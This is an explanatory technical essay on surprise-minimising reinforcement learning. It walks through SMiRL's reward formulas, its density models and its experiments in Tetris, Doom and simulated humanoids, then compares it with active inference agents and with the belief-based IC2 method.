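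The total surprise does bound the entropy of the episode taken as one long sequence. Here that entropy is 0.69 nats, the entropy of the single coin flip at the start. The agent therefore has no incentive to reach the same condition in every episode. It can keep the lamp on in one episode and off in the next and score equally well. This suits the aim of doing without written preferences, but it also means that a low total surprise is not evidence that the agent will behave the same way each time.

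### Why the policy must see the density

SMiRL's policy needs information about the agent's history as well as the current state, because the reward for a state depends on that history. A tall stack of blocks reduces the reward only a little if the board has been cluttered all along, but a great deal if it has been empty. The board alone would not explain why the same action on the same board earned different rewards.

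Berseth and colleagues solve this by giving the policy an augmented state made up of the environment's state, the density's parameters θ, and the time step t. The time step is necessary because it determines how far one more observation will shift the density. If a square on the board has been full in one state out of two and is then empty, its estimated probability of being empty rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If it has been full in 50 states out of 100, the same observation raises the estimate only to 0.505. In an episode of fixed length, t also indicates how much time remains.

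With these additions the problem is Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current augmented state and the action. The environment determines the probabilities of the next state. The new θ is then calculated from that state and the old θ, t increases by one, and the reward depends only on the new state and the old θ. The problem is also stationary, because these rules are the same at every step and in every episode. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed for such problems, and Berseth and colleagues conclude that they will converge to locally optimal policies. Such guarantees do not always hold for the neural networks used in practice, but the problem at least stays the same during training.

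Seeing θ and t also lets the agent accept surprise now to reduce it later. Berseth describes two ways for the agent to increase its reward: go to states that are already familiar, or go to states that will change the density so that later ones become familiar. A greedy agent would only do the first, so it would stay out in a storm once it had grown used to storms. SMiRL's policy maximises the sum of rewards over the episode, and the agent can learn from many earlier episodes that an unfamiliar room becomes familiar if it stays there. In one test, a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent learned to look for doors whose positions changed in every episode, even though the search was surprising.

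### Tetris: a probability for every square

For their Tetris model, with its separate probability for each square, Berseth and colleagues write the reward as

r(s) = Σ [sᵢ ln θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − θᵢ)]

where sᵢ is 1 if square i is full and 0 if it is empty, and θᵢ is the share of states so far in which the square was full. Only one of the two terms therefore counts for each square. If the history holds t states, the agent can update this share without storing them:

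new θᵢ = (t θᵢ + sᵢ) / (t + 1)

Suppose that each of the 40 squares has been full 10% of the time. An empty board then gives a reward of 40 × ln 0.9, or −4.2, and a board with 12 full squares gives 12 × ln 0.1 + 28 × ln 0.9, or −30.6. Each full square lowers the reward by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. In this version of the game, pieces have three squares and rows have four, so landing a piece lowers the reward by 6.6 nats and clearing a row raises it by 8.8. This gives the agent an incentive to clear rows, although it has never received points for doing so.

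A typical board under this density has four full squares and gets a reward of about −13.0, well below the reward for the empty board. The highest reward therefore goes to the single most probable board, even though the agent may hardly ever have seen it. As the agent keeps moving towards the most probable state, that state becomes more common, the density sharpens around it, and the reward for being there rises further.

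Real histories are less uniform. Berseth reports that, as an episode goes on, the density comes to favour blocks only in the bottom row. If the squares in that row have been full 60% of the time and all the others 2%, a three-square piece laid flat along the bottom raises the reward by 1.2 nats relative to leaving those squares empty. The same piece standing upright, with two squares above the bottom row, lowers it by 7.4 nats. Good Tetris players also avoid building upwards, but for a different reason.

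The formula does not inherently favour empty boards. If the squares had been full 90% of the time, a full board would earn −4.2 and an empty one −92.1, so an agent with that history would do better by keeping the board full. In Tetris, the agent favours empty boards because the game's rules start its history with one, not because the designers specified that preference.

Without the add-one rule, plain frequencies can make surprise infinite. In Tetris, every θᵢ is exactly 0 after the opening board, so the reward is minus infinity when the first piece appears. The same happens when a square with a θᵢ of exactly 1 first empties. Even an unchanged board can make a program fail, because the term for an empty square with a θᵢ of 0 includes 0 × ln 0, which ordinary computer arithmetic does not evaluate as 0.

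A working program therefore needs some smoothing, and the amount matters early in an episode. Under the add-one rule, each θᵢ is 1/3 after a single empty board, so a board with the first piece on it is about 2 nats more surprising than another empty one. If the program instead keeps every θᵢ between 0.001 and 0.999, the difference is nearly 21 nats. That ties the agent closely to the opening board, whereas the add-one rule leaves it free to develop different habits from the start.

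### Bell curves for images and bodies

For the shooting games and the simulated humanoid, Berseth and colleagues use a bell curve for each number in the state, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ taken from the episode so far. In the shooting games these numbers come from a heavily shrunken image of the screen. For the humanoid they are the rotations of its joints and the velocities of its limbs. The reward is

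r(s) = −Σ [ln σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)]

This leaves out a constant of 0.92 nats for each number, which makes no difference as long as all episodes have the same length. The squared term penalises departures from the average, more heavily when the history has been steady. The ln σᵢ term rewards a steady history in itself. As with the Tetris squares, the program needs a safeguard, because σᵢ is zero after one observation.

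The running updates are

new μ = (t μ + s) / (t + 1)

new σ² = [t (σ² + μ²) + s²] / (t + 1) − (new μ)²

where s is the new state and t the number of states before it. The second line works because the variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and σ² + μ² recovers the old average of the squares. The appendix to the SMiRL paper prints s instead of s² in this formula. That cannot be right. If the agent observes 10 and then 10 again, the variance should be zero, but the printed version gives (100 + 10)/2 − 100, or −45. It is probably only a misprint, since elsewhere the authors define σ as the ordinary sample standard deviation.

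With this reward, an agent can gain by accepting more surprise now in return for less later. For example, suppose an agent with one sensor has taken ten noisy readings with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If it stays, the surprise of each further reading will average at least 0.5 nats, leaving out the constant term. It could instead move to a still place where the sensor always reads 3.

| Still readings so far | Mean | Standard deviation | Surprise of the next still reading |
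|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.29 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.66 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 2.25 | 1.39 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 0.91 | −0.05 |

The curve first widens to cover both places and then narrows around the new one. From the thirtieth reading in the still place onwards, each reading is less surprising than an average one in the noisy place. By the eighty-sixth at the latest, this lower surprise has offset all the extra surprise caused by moving.

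The table also shows a weakness of a single bell curve. After ten readings in each place, the most probable reading is 1.5, which the agent has never had. Such a curve cannot represent two separate habits, such as sitting and standing, and it gives the highest reward to something in between.

Treating each number separately causes a similar problem. If two squares on a board are always both full or both empty, with even odds, their joint entropy is 0.69 nats, but a model with a separate probability for each square gives an average surprise of 1.39 nats. The agent cannot learn to expect the pattern, so it can reduce surprise only by making the squares more constant. Berseth and colleagues still found such simple densities good enough in many of their environments.

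### Learning what to measure

Pixels are a poor basis for judging familiarity because many of them can change when little has happened, such as when an enemy takes one step to the left. For images, Berseth and colleagues therefore tried a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, which is variational free energy with its sign reversed. The agent then fits its bell curves to these lists instead of the pixels.

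A single episode provides far too little data to train an autoencoder, so its networks keep learning across episodes. Only the bell curves are reset each time, and the policy receives their means and variances along with the time step. The episodes are therefore not entirely separate, because which images the networks encode as similar depends on all earlier episodes.

The reward in this version is not stationary, because it now depends on the encoder as well as on the history, and the encoder changes during training. If further training doubles the size of all the encoder's codes, every σᵢ doubles too, and the agent loses 0.69 nats of reward per number in the code even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The policy could allow for the change if it received the encoder's weights as input, but there are too many of them to feed in at each step. Berseth and colleagues concede that this could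 in theory prevent learning from converging. To make the reward change less often, they retrained the autoencoder for the humanoid only after every fourth round of data collection. They report that in practice the benefit of a better representation outweighed the problem, and that novelty-seeking methods usually have shifting rewards too.

### An online density and a fixed prior

The free-energy principle inspired SMiRL, but Berseth and colleagues distinguish it from most active inference agents. They say those agents encode the task's reward as a "global prior" and try to bring the distribution of their states close to it. SMiRL estimates the distribution of its own states as it acts, with no earlier data, and tries to make that estimate fit better over time.

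One of the works they have in mind is *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), which describes an agent whose model is deliberately biased towards favourable outcomes. The agent treats reward as another observation, and its designers specify in advance which rewards it should expect. It scores a plan by how far the predicted rewards diverge from the expected ones and by how much information the plan should bring. Because the designers have specified what counts as success, the agent can solve tasks that SMiRL's objective would not help with, such as reaching a distant goal in a static environment.

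SMiRL also differs mathematically from minimising the divergence of an agent's states from a fixed prior. That divergence is the states' average surprise under the prior minus their entropy, so an agent that minimises it has a reason to keep some variety. If the prior gives a lamp a 0.7 probability of being on, the agent does best by matching that figure and leaving the lamp off in three steps out of ten. A SMiRL agent that had seen the lamp on in seven steps out of ten would instead keep it on until the end of the episode. It updates its density online from the states it visits, so each further step with the lamp on would move its estimate closer to 1 and reinforce the behaviour.

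The two approaches overlap. A SMiRL designer can place chosen states in the agent's history before the episode begins, as Berseth and colleagues did with patterns of blocks in Tetris. These states act like a prior whose influence fades as the agent gathers its own experience. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison of the theory with reinforcement learning, notes that an active inference agent can also learn its own preferences if its designer lets it revise the prior.

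Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, built an agent of that kind called Pepper. It first learned a model of its world from random actions. It then went through a series of short episodes without reward, starting with equal preferences for all states. After each episode, it added to its preference for the states it had been in. Pepper's preferences stay fixed within an episode and carry over to the next, whereas SMiRL refits its density at every step and discards it when the episode ends.

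Pepper also plans with expected free energy, so it values information as well as familiarity. On a frozen lake that never changed, it settled into a small area and came to prefer it. When Sajid and colleagues kept rearranging the lake, its preferences stayed uncertain and it kept exploring. SMiRL is based on the expectation that instability will make an agent impose order, but Pepper could not do so because the lake changed on a fixed schedule whatever Pepper did.

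## What SMiRL agents learned, and what the experiments depended on

Berseth and colleagues tested whether instability really does push a surprise-minimising agent to impose order. They used video games and a simulated humanoid.

The experiments compared SMiRL with two novelty-seeking methods. ICM (the intrinsic curiosity module) rewards an agent for reaching situations that it predicted badly. RND (random network distillation) trains one neural network to copy the output of a second network, whose weights are random and never change. The copy is poor for unfamiliar images, so its error can serve as a reward for novelty. Another agent, the oracle, learned from the true task reward, to show what the learning algorithm could achieve with the real goal. An early version of the paper used five training runs with different random seeds for the games and three for the humanoid. The final version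 used six and twelve.

### Tetris and Doom

For each Tetris piece, the agent chose one of four columns and one of four orientations. Berseth and colleagues counted how many rows it cleared and how often the blocks reached the top within 100 steps. After 2,000 rounds of training, SMiRL agents had stopped losing and played about as well as the oracle. The novelty-seeking agents got worse as they trained, because they could make more varied patterns by leaving rows uncleared.

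Hugessen and colleagues, from Berseth's group, later repeated the Tetris experiment with the original game code and five seeds. They found that surprise-minimising agents consistently survived to the end of a 200-step episode, and that surprise was a better learning signal than the task reward. They describe the task reward as one for clearing rows, but according to their appendix it was −100 for losing and 0 at every other step. An agent with that reward gets no feedback until it loses, whereas a SMiRL agent gets a score for every board. Some of SMiRL's advantage may therefore come from more frequent feedback.

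The other two games were based on the shooting game Doom. In TakeCover, the fireball game, the player can only step left or right. SMiRL agents learned to dodge almost as well as the oracle, and did even better when they judged familiarity from an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels. In DefendTheLine, enemies also advance on the player, who has a gun and limited ammunition. The main result from that game is about adding a surprise term to a task reward.

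ICM and RND are weak baselines in these games, since an agent rewarded for variety will do badly when variety comes from clutter and explosions. The comparison with the oracle is more informative, because it suggests that in Tetris and TakeCover the states that are easy to keep familiar are largely the ones a good player would want.

### A body that can fall

The humanoid tasks put a simulated robot in danger of falling. On the cliff, it started near the edge in a random pose, moving forward at 1 metre per second. On the treadmill, the belt carried it backwards at the same speed. On the pedestal, random forces pushed it and boxes of random sizes flew at it. Berseth and colleagues counted a fall when any part of the robot except its feet touched the ground, or when the robot dropped at least 5 metres below the platform.

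SMiRL agents learned to brace themselves at the cliff edge, hop forward on the treadmill and keep their balance on the pedestal. ICM agents jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, falling in many different ways.

The treadmill was harder than the other two tasks. SMiRL alone had difficulty producing a walking gait, and adding ICM's novelty reward improved the gait and kept the robot on the belt longer. On the pedestal, the novelty reward sped up learning but led to a similar final result. Berseth and colleagues point out that SMiRL doesn't encourage exploration any more than other rewards do. A robot has to step forward by chance at least once before it can learn that doing so prevents the surprise of falling off the belt.

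The same need is clearer in HauntedHouse, the maze with pursuing enemies and moving doors. The agent starts on the left and sees only the area around it, and the doors lead to a safe room on the right that the enemies can't enter. The SMiRL objective rewarded the agent for staying in the safe room, but to find it, the agent also needed a count bonus, an extra reward for visiting places it had rarely been. With the bonus, it learned to accept more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later.

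SMiRL discards its history after each episode, which may add to the difficulty. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) suggests that this reset removes any incentive to return to states from earlier in the agent's lifetime and strengthens the incentive to reduce entropy immediately. An agent may therefore settle for a nearby hiding place even when a longer search would lead to a much quieter one.

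### Measuring whether an environment is unstable

These tasks were Berseth and colleagues' own selection, so they also needed a way to check that the environments were unstable. Their measure, the relative entropy gap, compares the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one that minimises surprise, one that seeks novelty with RND, and one that acts at random. It adds two differences:

gap = [H(SMiRL) − H(random)] + [H(RND) − H(random)]

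In an unstable environment, random behaviour already leads to many different states, so novelty-seeking can raise entropy only a little while SMiRL can lower it a lot, and the gap is negative. In a stable environment, random behaviour changes little, so novelty-seeking has more room to raise entropy than SMiRL has to lower it, and the gap is positive.

Berseth and colleagues report gaps, averaged over three seeds, of −43.4 for DefendTheLine, −10.4 for Tetris, −8.5 for TakeCover and +14.3 for Berzerk, an Atari game in which the player shoots robots in a maze. The TakeCover figure probably contains a sign error. SMiRL's entropy was 7.3 below that of random play, and a gap of −8.5 requires RND's entropy to be 1.2 below that of random play too. The appendix's raw entropies show RND 1.2 above random play, which would make the gap −6.1, still negative.

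The measure is built from differences between entropies, so it does not depend on the units of measurement. But it does depend on how many numbers describe the state, so scores of −43.4 for DefendTheLine and −10.4 for Tetris on a forty-square board do not mean that DefendTheLine is four times as unstable.

More seriously, the gap depends on how well SMiRL itself has learned. In RiverRaid, an Atari game in which the player flies up a scrolling river, SMiRL ended with an entropy of 274.9, compared with 269.1 for a random policy, so it did slightly worse than chance at its own objective. The agent may have had little control over the scenery, or the training may have failed. In either case, the gap is a poor measure of how much disruption the environment contains. An environment with plenty of disruption that the agent can't influence would give a gap near zero.

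A negative gap does not guarantee useful behaviour either, because low entropy does not always accompany success at the task. Hugessen and colleagues found that in simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the task reward had about the same entropy as agents that acted at random. An agent therefore learns little about how to play these games well from minimising surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that in a static maze, staying put minimises surprise.

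### When losing is the best move

Berseth and colleagues changed the rules so that agents could not end episodes early to get back to a familiar opening scene. They gave all episodes the same length and made the player invulnerable in the Doom games. In Tetris, the board emptied when the blocks reached the top, but the episode and the agent's history continued.

A simplified game of Tetris shows how much such rules can matter. Suppose that every piece is a straight line of three squares. A good player lays three pieces flat on top of one another in the left three columns, then drops the fourth upright into the right-hand column. That clears three rows and leaves the board empty. A bad player lays every piece flat in the left three columns, so the tenth piece reaches the top. Applying the add-one rule to each of the forty squares gives these totals:

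| Play, and what happens after a loss | Boards observed | Total surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Good play, no losses | 100 | 708 |
| Bad play; the board empties after each loss | 100 | 1,595 |
| Bad play; the piled-up board stays until the episode ends | 100 | 747 |
| Bad play; the first loss ends the episode | 10 | 210 |

The Tetris reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, and an extra step can never raise the total. If a loss ends the episode, the bad player therefore gets the best score by observing fewer boards. A fixed episode length removes this incentive, but if the piled-up board stayed in place after the loss, it would soon become familiar, and the bad player would score almost as well as the good one. In an episode 12 boards longer, the bad player would score higher. The good player outscores the bad one by a wide margin only when the board empties after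 each loss, because the pile then keeps growing and vanishing and the bad player never gets used to any one height.

Rewards from bell curves can be positive or negative, which makes the effect of episode length less predictable. In the Doom games, Berseth and colleagues fitted the density to images of 10 by 13 pixels. Recording brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 would raise the reward by ln 255, or 5.5 nats, for each pixel, which adds about 720 nats per step for the same behaviour. If episodes varied in length, this change of units could turn an agent that tried to die quickly into one that stayed alive as long as possible. Giving every episode the same length solves the problem without giving the agent any information about the task.

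The Tetris reset does provide such information, because it makes losing disruptive. It is a modest addition, since many games start again after a loss, but it contributes to the finding that SMiRL agents learn not to lose. In TakeCover the agent can't die, so its dodging is evidence only that it learned to avoid the unusual images that fireballs produce.

The humanoid may have learned to stay upright because a rule ended the episode after a fall. Berseth and colleagues also ran the humanoid tasks without early termination, and they report that the treadmill was hard to optimise in this setting. These runs test the objective better because falling no longer affected the length of the episode, so only changes in the robot's own observations could discourage it from falling. A robot that has fallen on solid ground can lie still, and after a while lying still is as predictable as standing.

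### What the density could see

The experimenters also chose which observations the density would cover. For the humanoid, these were its joint rotations and limb velocities. Including the velocities made falling very surprising, even though nobody told the humanoid to avoid it. After one second of free fall, each limb is moving downwards at nearly 10 metres per second. If each limb's vertical speed had previously had a standard deviation of half a metre per second, the squared term in the reward would penalise this by about 190 nats per limb. A humanoid that observed only its joint angles could fall off the cliff in a fixed pose without any surprise.

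The same list of observations may help explain why the treadmill was difficult, because it leaves out the robot's position on the belt. A robot that stands still moves backwards at a constant speed. Once it is used to that speed, it observes nothing unusual until it reaches the end, so it gets no earlier signal that could teach it to step forward in time.

In the Doom games, the policy received the last four frames, but the density covered only one shrunken frame. A distant enemy probably barely changes this 130-pixel image, while a nearby explosion can change a large part of it. In Tetris, the density covered the board but not the shape of the next piece, which only the policy received. Leaving out the shape is harmless because it is random whatever the agent does, so including it would add the same average surprise to every policy.

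These choices are less worrying because SMiRL did not work only with carefully selected observations. Adding an autoencoder, which learned its own summary of the agent's observations, often improved both the speed of learning and the final result. The benefit was especially large on the treadmill, where agents moved much more successfully. An autoencoder reduces the designer's influence, but the designer still chooses which observations it receives.

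### Seeding the history

A designer can give the agent an explicit goal by seeding its history with chosen states. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues seeded the history with an image of a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to imitate the pattern. They illustrate this with frames from two episodes, which show that the method can work but not how reliably.

The instruction is stronger when the designer provides more examples. Suppose the history contains one image of the pattern and one empty board. Under the add-one rule, a square that is full in the pattern has a probability of one half of being full, so the agent has no preference for filling it. With eight copies of the pattern and one empty board, the probability is 9/11, and leaving the square empty produces 1.5 nats more surprise than filling it. More copies would also make the pattern's influence last longer.

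Seeding is useful because it requires only examples of the desired states, not a record of the actions that led to them. But the designer then supplies the preference, as in the mountain car example, which SMiRL without seeding avoids.

### Surprise as an added reward

In practice, a designer who already has a task reward can add surprise minimisation to it:

r = r(task) + α × r(SMiRL)

The weight α determines how much familiarity counts. Berseth and colleagues added the SMiRL reward to the task reward in DefendTheLine, where the player earned one point for each step it survived. These agents learned faster than agents with the task reward alone or with the task reward plus an ICM or RND bonus.

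Berseth and colleagues also trained the humanoid to walk at 1 metre per second. The task reward was exp(−1.5d²), where d is the difference between the robot's speed and the target. Walking at exactly the target speed earns 1 per time step, and standing still earns 0.22. With the SMiRL reward added, the robot fell significantly less during training and its walking improved faster. It fell even less when its history started with eight examples of walking, each 256 time steps long. This combination suits tasks with many ways to fail and only a narrow range of ways to succeed. Berseth and colleagues suggest that it might also compensate for mistakes in a designer's reward by discouraging unusual behaviour.

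Other research groups have mostly adopted this combined form, so their results do not show whether minimising surprise can produce useful behaviour on its own. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), for example, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues trained a program to set hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers, to shift their consumption to cheaper hours. With a SMiRL weight of 0.12, the program reached its best result after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without SMiRL, and the final task reward was the same. A weight of 0.01 made no significant difference, while weights of 0.25 and above did worse than no SMiRL. The useful range was narrow, and the researchers had to find it by checking performance on the task.

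The program also moved consumption into a large peak just before the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues concede that such peaks would be bad for the grid on a large scale, but blame the simulation and task reward, which didn't account for them. The added reward favoured consistency from one day to the next, and a peak at the same time every day meets that criterion.

Another proposed benefit is generalisation, or good performance in situations not met in training. *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* (Chen, 2020) tested this on two games that generate new levels automatically. In BossFight, where the player dodges lasers and tries to destroy a spaceship, adding a reward for low surprise improved scores on unseen levels. In CoinRun, where the player crosses platforms to reach a coin, it lowered training scores and left scores on unseen levels about the same.

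The CoinRun result is hard to interpret because the agent without the surprise reward had no failure of generalisation to repair. Towards the end of training, it averaged 9.37 on unseen levels and 7.78 on training levels, although agents usually do worse on unseen levels. Chen suggests that the method suited BossFight better because the goal of that game is to stay intact. BossFight's background is also mostly still, whereas in CoinRun the whole scene shifts whenever the player moves. A density based on pixels would therefore penalise the movement needed to reach the coin.

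Unlike SMiRL, Chen's version fits the density to recent batches of training data from many episodes. A state is therefore familiar if it is typical of recent training, and an agent cannot make a new place familiar just by staying there. Agents performed poorly when the surprise reward dominated, and the weights that worked were one ten-thousandth in CoinRun and one millionth in BossFight. The weights had to be this small partly because the surprise reward was a sum over 4,096 pixels. *Energy-based Surprise Minimization for Multi-Agent Value Factorization* (2020) cites Chen's work for the general claim that penalising surprise improves generalisation, but Chen's evidence comes from only one of two games.

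*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared real mice with simulated agents in an arena where a robot predator chased them. By the researchers' measure, the mice paused near the entrance before setting out in about 28% of runs, whereas a standard reinforcement-learning agent never did. Han and colleagues added a SMiRL-style reward to try to make the agent more cautious, but it still didn't wait. They think this is because the reward penalises all surprising changes equally, including a move from danger to safety. When they instead penalised situations in which the estimated value of different actions varied widely, and gave extra weight to bad experiences, the agent waited in about 32% of runs.

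This is only indirect evidence about SMiRL, because Han and colleagues changed the objective. They considered a full density too computationally demanding to estimate, so they used the error in predicting the next internal state. This error can be low for a rare event and high for a common one, so it doesn't always match SMiRL's measure of surprise. The paper also gives the SMiRL reward as −ln p, which would reward the agent for surprise, although the text describes a penalty. If the code used that sign, the experiment tested novelty-seeking rather than surprise minimisation.

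## Surprise about observations or about the hidden state of the world

The Tetris agent saw the whole board, so it could not avoid seeing a pile of blocks, but an agent with a camera can turn away from whatever surprises it. In *Information is Power* (NeurIPS 2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues argue that such an agent should measure surprise over its beliefs about the whole world, including the parts it can't currently see. They call their method IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture). Several of them, including Berseth, had also developed SMiRL.

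### Avoiding, watching and controlling

Rhinehart and colleagues describe an agent in a field with trees, changing weather and a goat. While the agent chops down a tree, the goat wanders out of view. Nothing surprising reaches the camera, but the agent becomes less and less sure where the goat is. Its next action depends on whether it is trying to lower the entropy of its observations or of the world's hidden state.

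An agent that minimises the entropy of its next observation looks for a spot where little moves and ignores a wandering goat. If it instead minimises the entropy of its belief about the state of the world, it has to find the goat and keep track of it. If the goat walked the same circuit every day, the agent would leave it alone, because it could always work out where the goat was.

The third option is to minimise the entropy of latent-state visitation. A latent state is the model's internal estimate of the world, including parts out of view, and visitation is how often each latent state occurs over the episode. A goat walking a regular circuit still passes through many states, so this agent finds the goat and then builds a fence to restrict its movement.

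The second and third objectives differ by one term. Let qₜ be the agent's belief at step t and q̄ the average of its beliefs over T steps. Splitting the entropy of q̄ in the same way as average surprise gives

H(q̄) = (1/T) Σ H(qₜ) + (1/T) Σ KL(qₜ ‖ q̄)

The first term measures how unsure the agent is at a typical moment, and the agent can reduce it by watching. The second measures how much the agent's beliefs change during the episode. To bring both to zero, the agent has to know the state of the world and keep it from changing.

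Rhinehart and colleagues took the idea partly from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a door between two compartments of gas to gather the molecules on one side. The demon must observe the molecules to sort them, so it needs both information and control. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that they use the link to thermodynamics informally.

### How IC2 works

IC2 starts with a latent state-space model made of several neural networks. One predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. Another uses the new camera image to correct the prediction, which gives the agent's belief. A third reconstructs the image from the latent state. As with SMiRL's autoencoder, training maximises the evidence lower bound. When the goat leaves the picture, the image no longer corrects the prediction and the belief should spread out. The latent state has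 16 variables with 16 possible values each, so belief entropy ranges from zero to 16 × ln 16, or 44.4 nats.

The agent also records every belief it holds during the episode and uses their average as its density model. Unlike SMiRL's single bell curve, this average can represent two separate habits.

Two policies then collect data. The exploration policy earns reward where seven versions of the prediction network make different predictions, which leads it to things the model can't yet predict well. The control policy earns the IC2 reward. In every round, each policy plays 20 episodes, and all 40 are added to the model's training data. Exploration can therefore train the model to represent an object, but the control policy still has to learn how to act on it, because each policy learns only from its own episodes.

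The reward is the negative divergence of the current belief from the record:

r = −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄) = Σ qₜ(z) [ln q̄(z) − ln qₜ(z)]

Here q̄ covers only the episode so far. The reward is highest, at zero, when the current belief matches q̄. In Rhinehart and colleagues' formula, q̄ already includes the current belief, which limits the penalty to roughly the logarithm of the number of steps so far, or 4.6 nats at step 100.

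SMiRL's policy receives the density's parameters and the time step, but IC2's receives only the current belief. In IC2, the same belief can therefore lead to different rewards, depending on information that the policy does not receive directly.

### Five alternatives and a lamp next door

Rhinehart and colleagues compared this reward with several others. Niche creation applies SMiRL's reward to beliefs, using the expected log-probability of the current latent state under the record. Certainty is the negative entropy of the current belief. Information gain is how far the image moves the belief from the model's prediction. They also tested the sum of niche creation and information gain.

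The flickering lamp shows how these differ. Suppose it is in the next room and the agent's model represents it accurately. Once the agent has settled into a behaviour, it earns the following rewards per step, in nats:

| Reward | Stay in a dark room next door | Watch random flicker | Watch a known on-off alternation | Switch the lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL on observations | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
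| Certainty | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

Switching the lamp off is better than every alternative only under the niche-creation reward. Under information gain, watching random flicker earns more, and under certainty, watching and control earn the same. If the lamp alternates in a way the agent can predict perfectly, certainty gives it no reason to stop the change, but niche creation and IC2 do, because the record counts only how often each state occurs.

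The last row is a problem for IC2, whose reward is the niche-creation reward plus the entropy of the current belief. This reward penalises changes in belief but not uncertainty itself, so an agent in the dark room that always gives the lamp even odds of being on gets full reward. Rhinehart and colleagues include the entropy bonus to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a broader niche. With an ideal model, though, the bonus removes the penalty for hiding, which was the reason for switching from observations to beliefs.

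### What the agents did

Few standard tests combine a limited view with moving things that the agent can affect, so Rhinehart and colleagues built some of their own. In TwoRoom, one room is empty and the other contains particles that bounce off the walls. The agent can permanently stop a nearby particle by "tagging" it. The smaller version has 5 by 5 cells, two particles and a 3 by 3 view; the larger has 15 by 15 cells, five particles and a 5 by 5 view. In DefendTheCenter, a game based on Doom, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena and can only turn or shoot as monsters approach. In OneRoomCapture3D, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it or pin it against a wall.

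Each method was tested after 5 million steps of training, on 50 episodes for each of three random seeds (150 in all). The oracle in DefendTheCenter was the only learned agent that received a task reward. In the other environments, the oracle was a script that went straight to the nearest moving object and froze it.

SMiRL agents that minimised surprise about observations tended to hide. In TwoRoom, they often stayed in the empty room while the particles kept moving. The information-gain agents found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In DefendTheCenter, the information-gain agents turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth to keep it centred in view. The monster's random movements kept supplying reward, much as static does in the noisy-television problem.

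The IC2 agents tagged particles, froze the box and shot monsters. They and the summed-reward agents had the best control overall, and Rhinehart and colleagues report performance close to expert level in several environments. The summed-reward agents also did some watching, consistent with the table. In DefendTheCenter they behaved much like the information-gain agents. In OneRoomCapture3D they trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that this remaining movement provided extra information gain.

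By pinning the box, the agent also accepts surprise now to reduce it later. The IC2 and niche-creation rewards fell while the agent approached and trapped the box, then rose afterwards.

Another baseline used empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the maximum information that an agent's possible actions can carry about a future state. An agent that can choose whether a lamp will be on or off has 0.69 nats of empowerment over it, even if it never touches the switch. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, the empowerment agents looked at the moving objects somewhat more than random agents did, but did not control them. This may be because tagging is permanent, so an agent can no longer influence a particle once it has tagged it.

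With three seeds, small differences between the best methods mean little, and some runs with the summed reward performed badly. The contrast between hiding and tagging is more convincing because it recurred across different environments. But control was also easy in these tests. A single action stopped a particle for good, whereas building a fence around a goat takes many steps that earn no reward until the fence is finished.

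### An agent has to know what it is missing

If the agent's model contains no lamp, every reward in the table is zero in the dark room, however much the lamp next door flickers. A demon that did not know about the molecules would likewise have no reason to sort them. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that an agent whose model leaves out moving objects could stay where it is, and they add an exploration policy to address this. Their main comparison changes the reward but keeps the exploration policy, so it does not show how much of IC2's success depends on exploration.

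The model must also keep track of objects after they leave the picture. The niche-creation agents in DefendTheCenter probably had trouble with this. They shot the monsters in view at the start of the episode, then alternated between turning left and right so that the camera stayed on the area they had cleared. Their reward depended on beliefs rather than images, so with an accurate model, uncertainty about the monsters behind them would have reduced it. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute IC2's better result to its entropy bonus, which encouraged its agents to keep turning and find more monsters. If they are right, the bonus helped to prevent hiding, even though in theory it removes the penalty for hiding.

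A related risk is that the agent could earn reward by making its model worse. If training the control policy also changed the world model, the two could settle on a latent state that left out anything difficult to control. IC2 does not pass the policy's learning signal back to the model. Rhinehart and colleagues chose this for simplicity, but it also prevents the policy's training from degrading the model in this way.

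### Does a steady sensor mean a steady world?

Friston's theory also aims to lower the entropy of the world's hidden states, but does so through the senses. Friston and Ao (2011) say in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* that lowering the entropy of sensory states also lowers that of hidden states, under two assumptions. The mapping from hidden to sensory states must be a diffeomorphism, meaning that it is smooth and one-to-one with a smooth inverse, and its sensitivity must be the same everywhere. The two entropies then differ only by a constant, so lowering one lowers the other. For example, switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the entropy of its readings by a constant, and in either unit, anything that makes the readings vary less also makes the temperature vary less.

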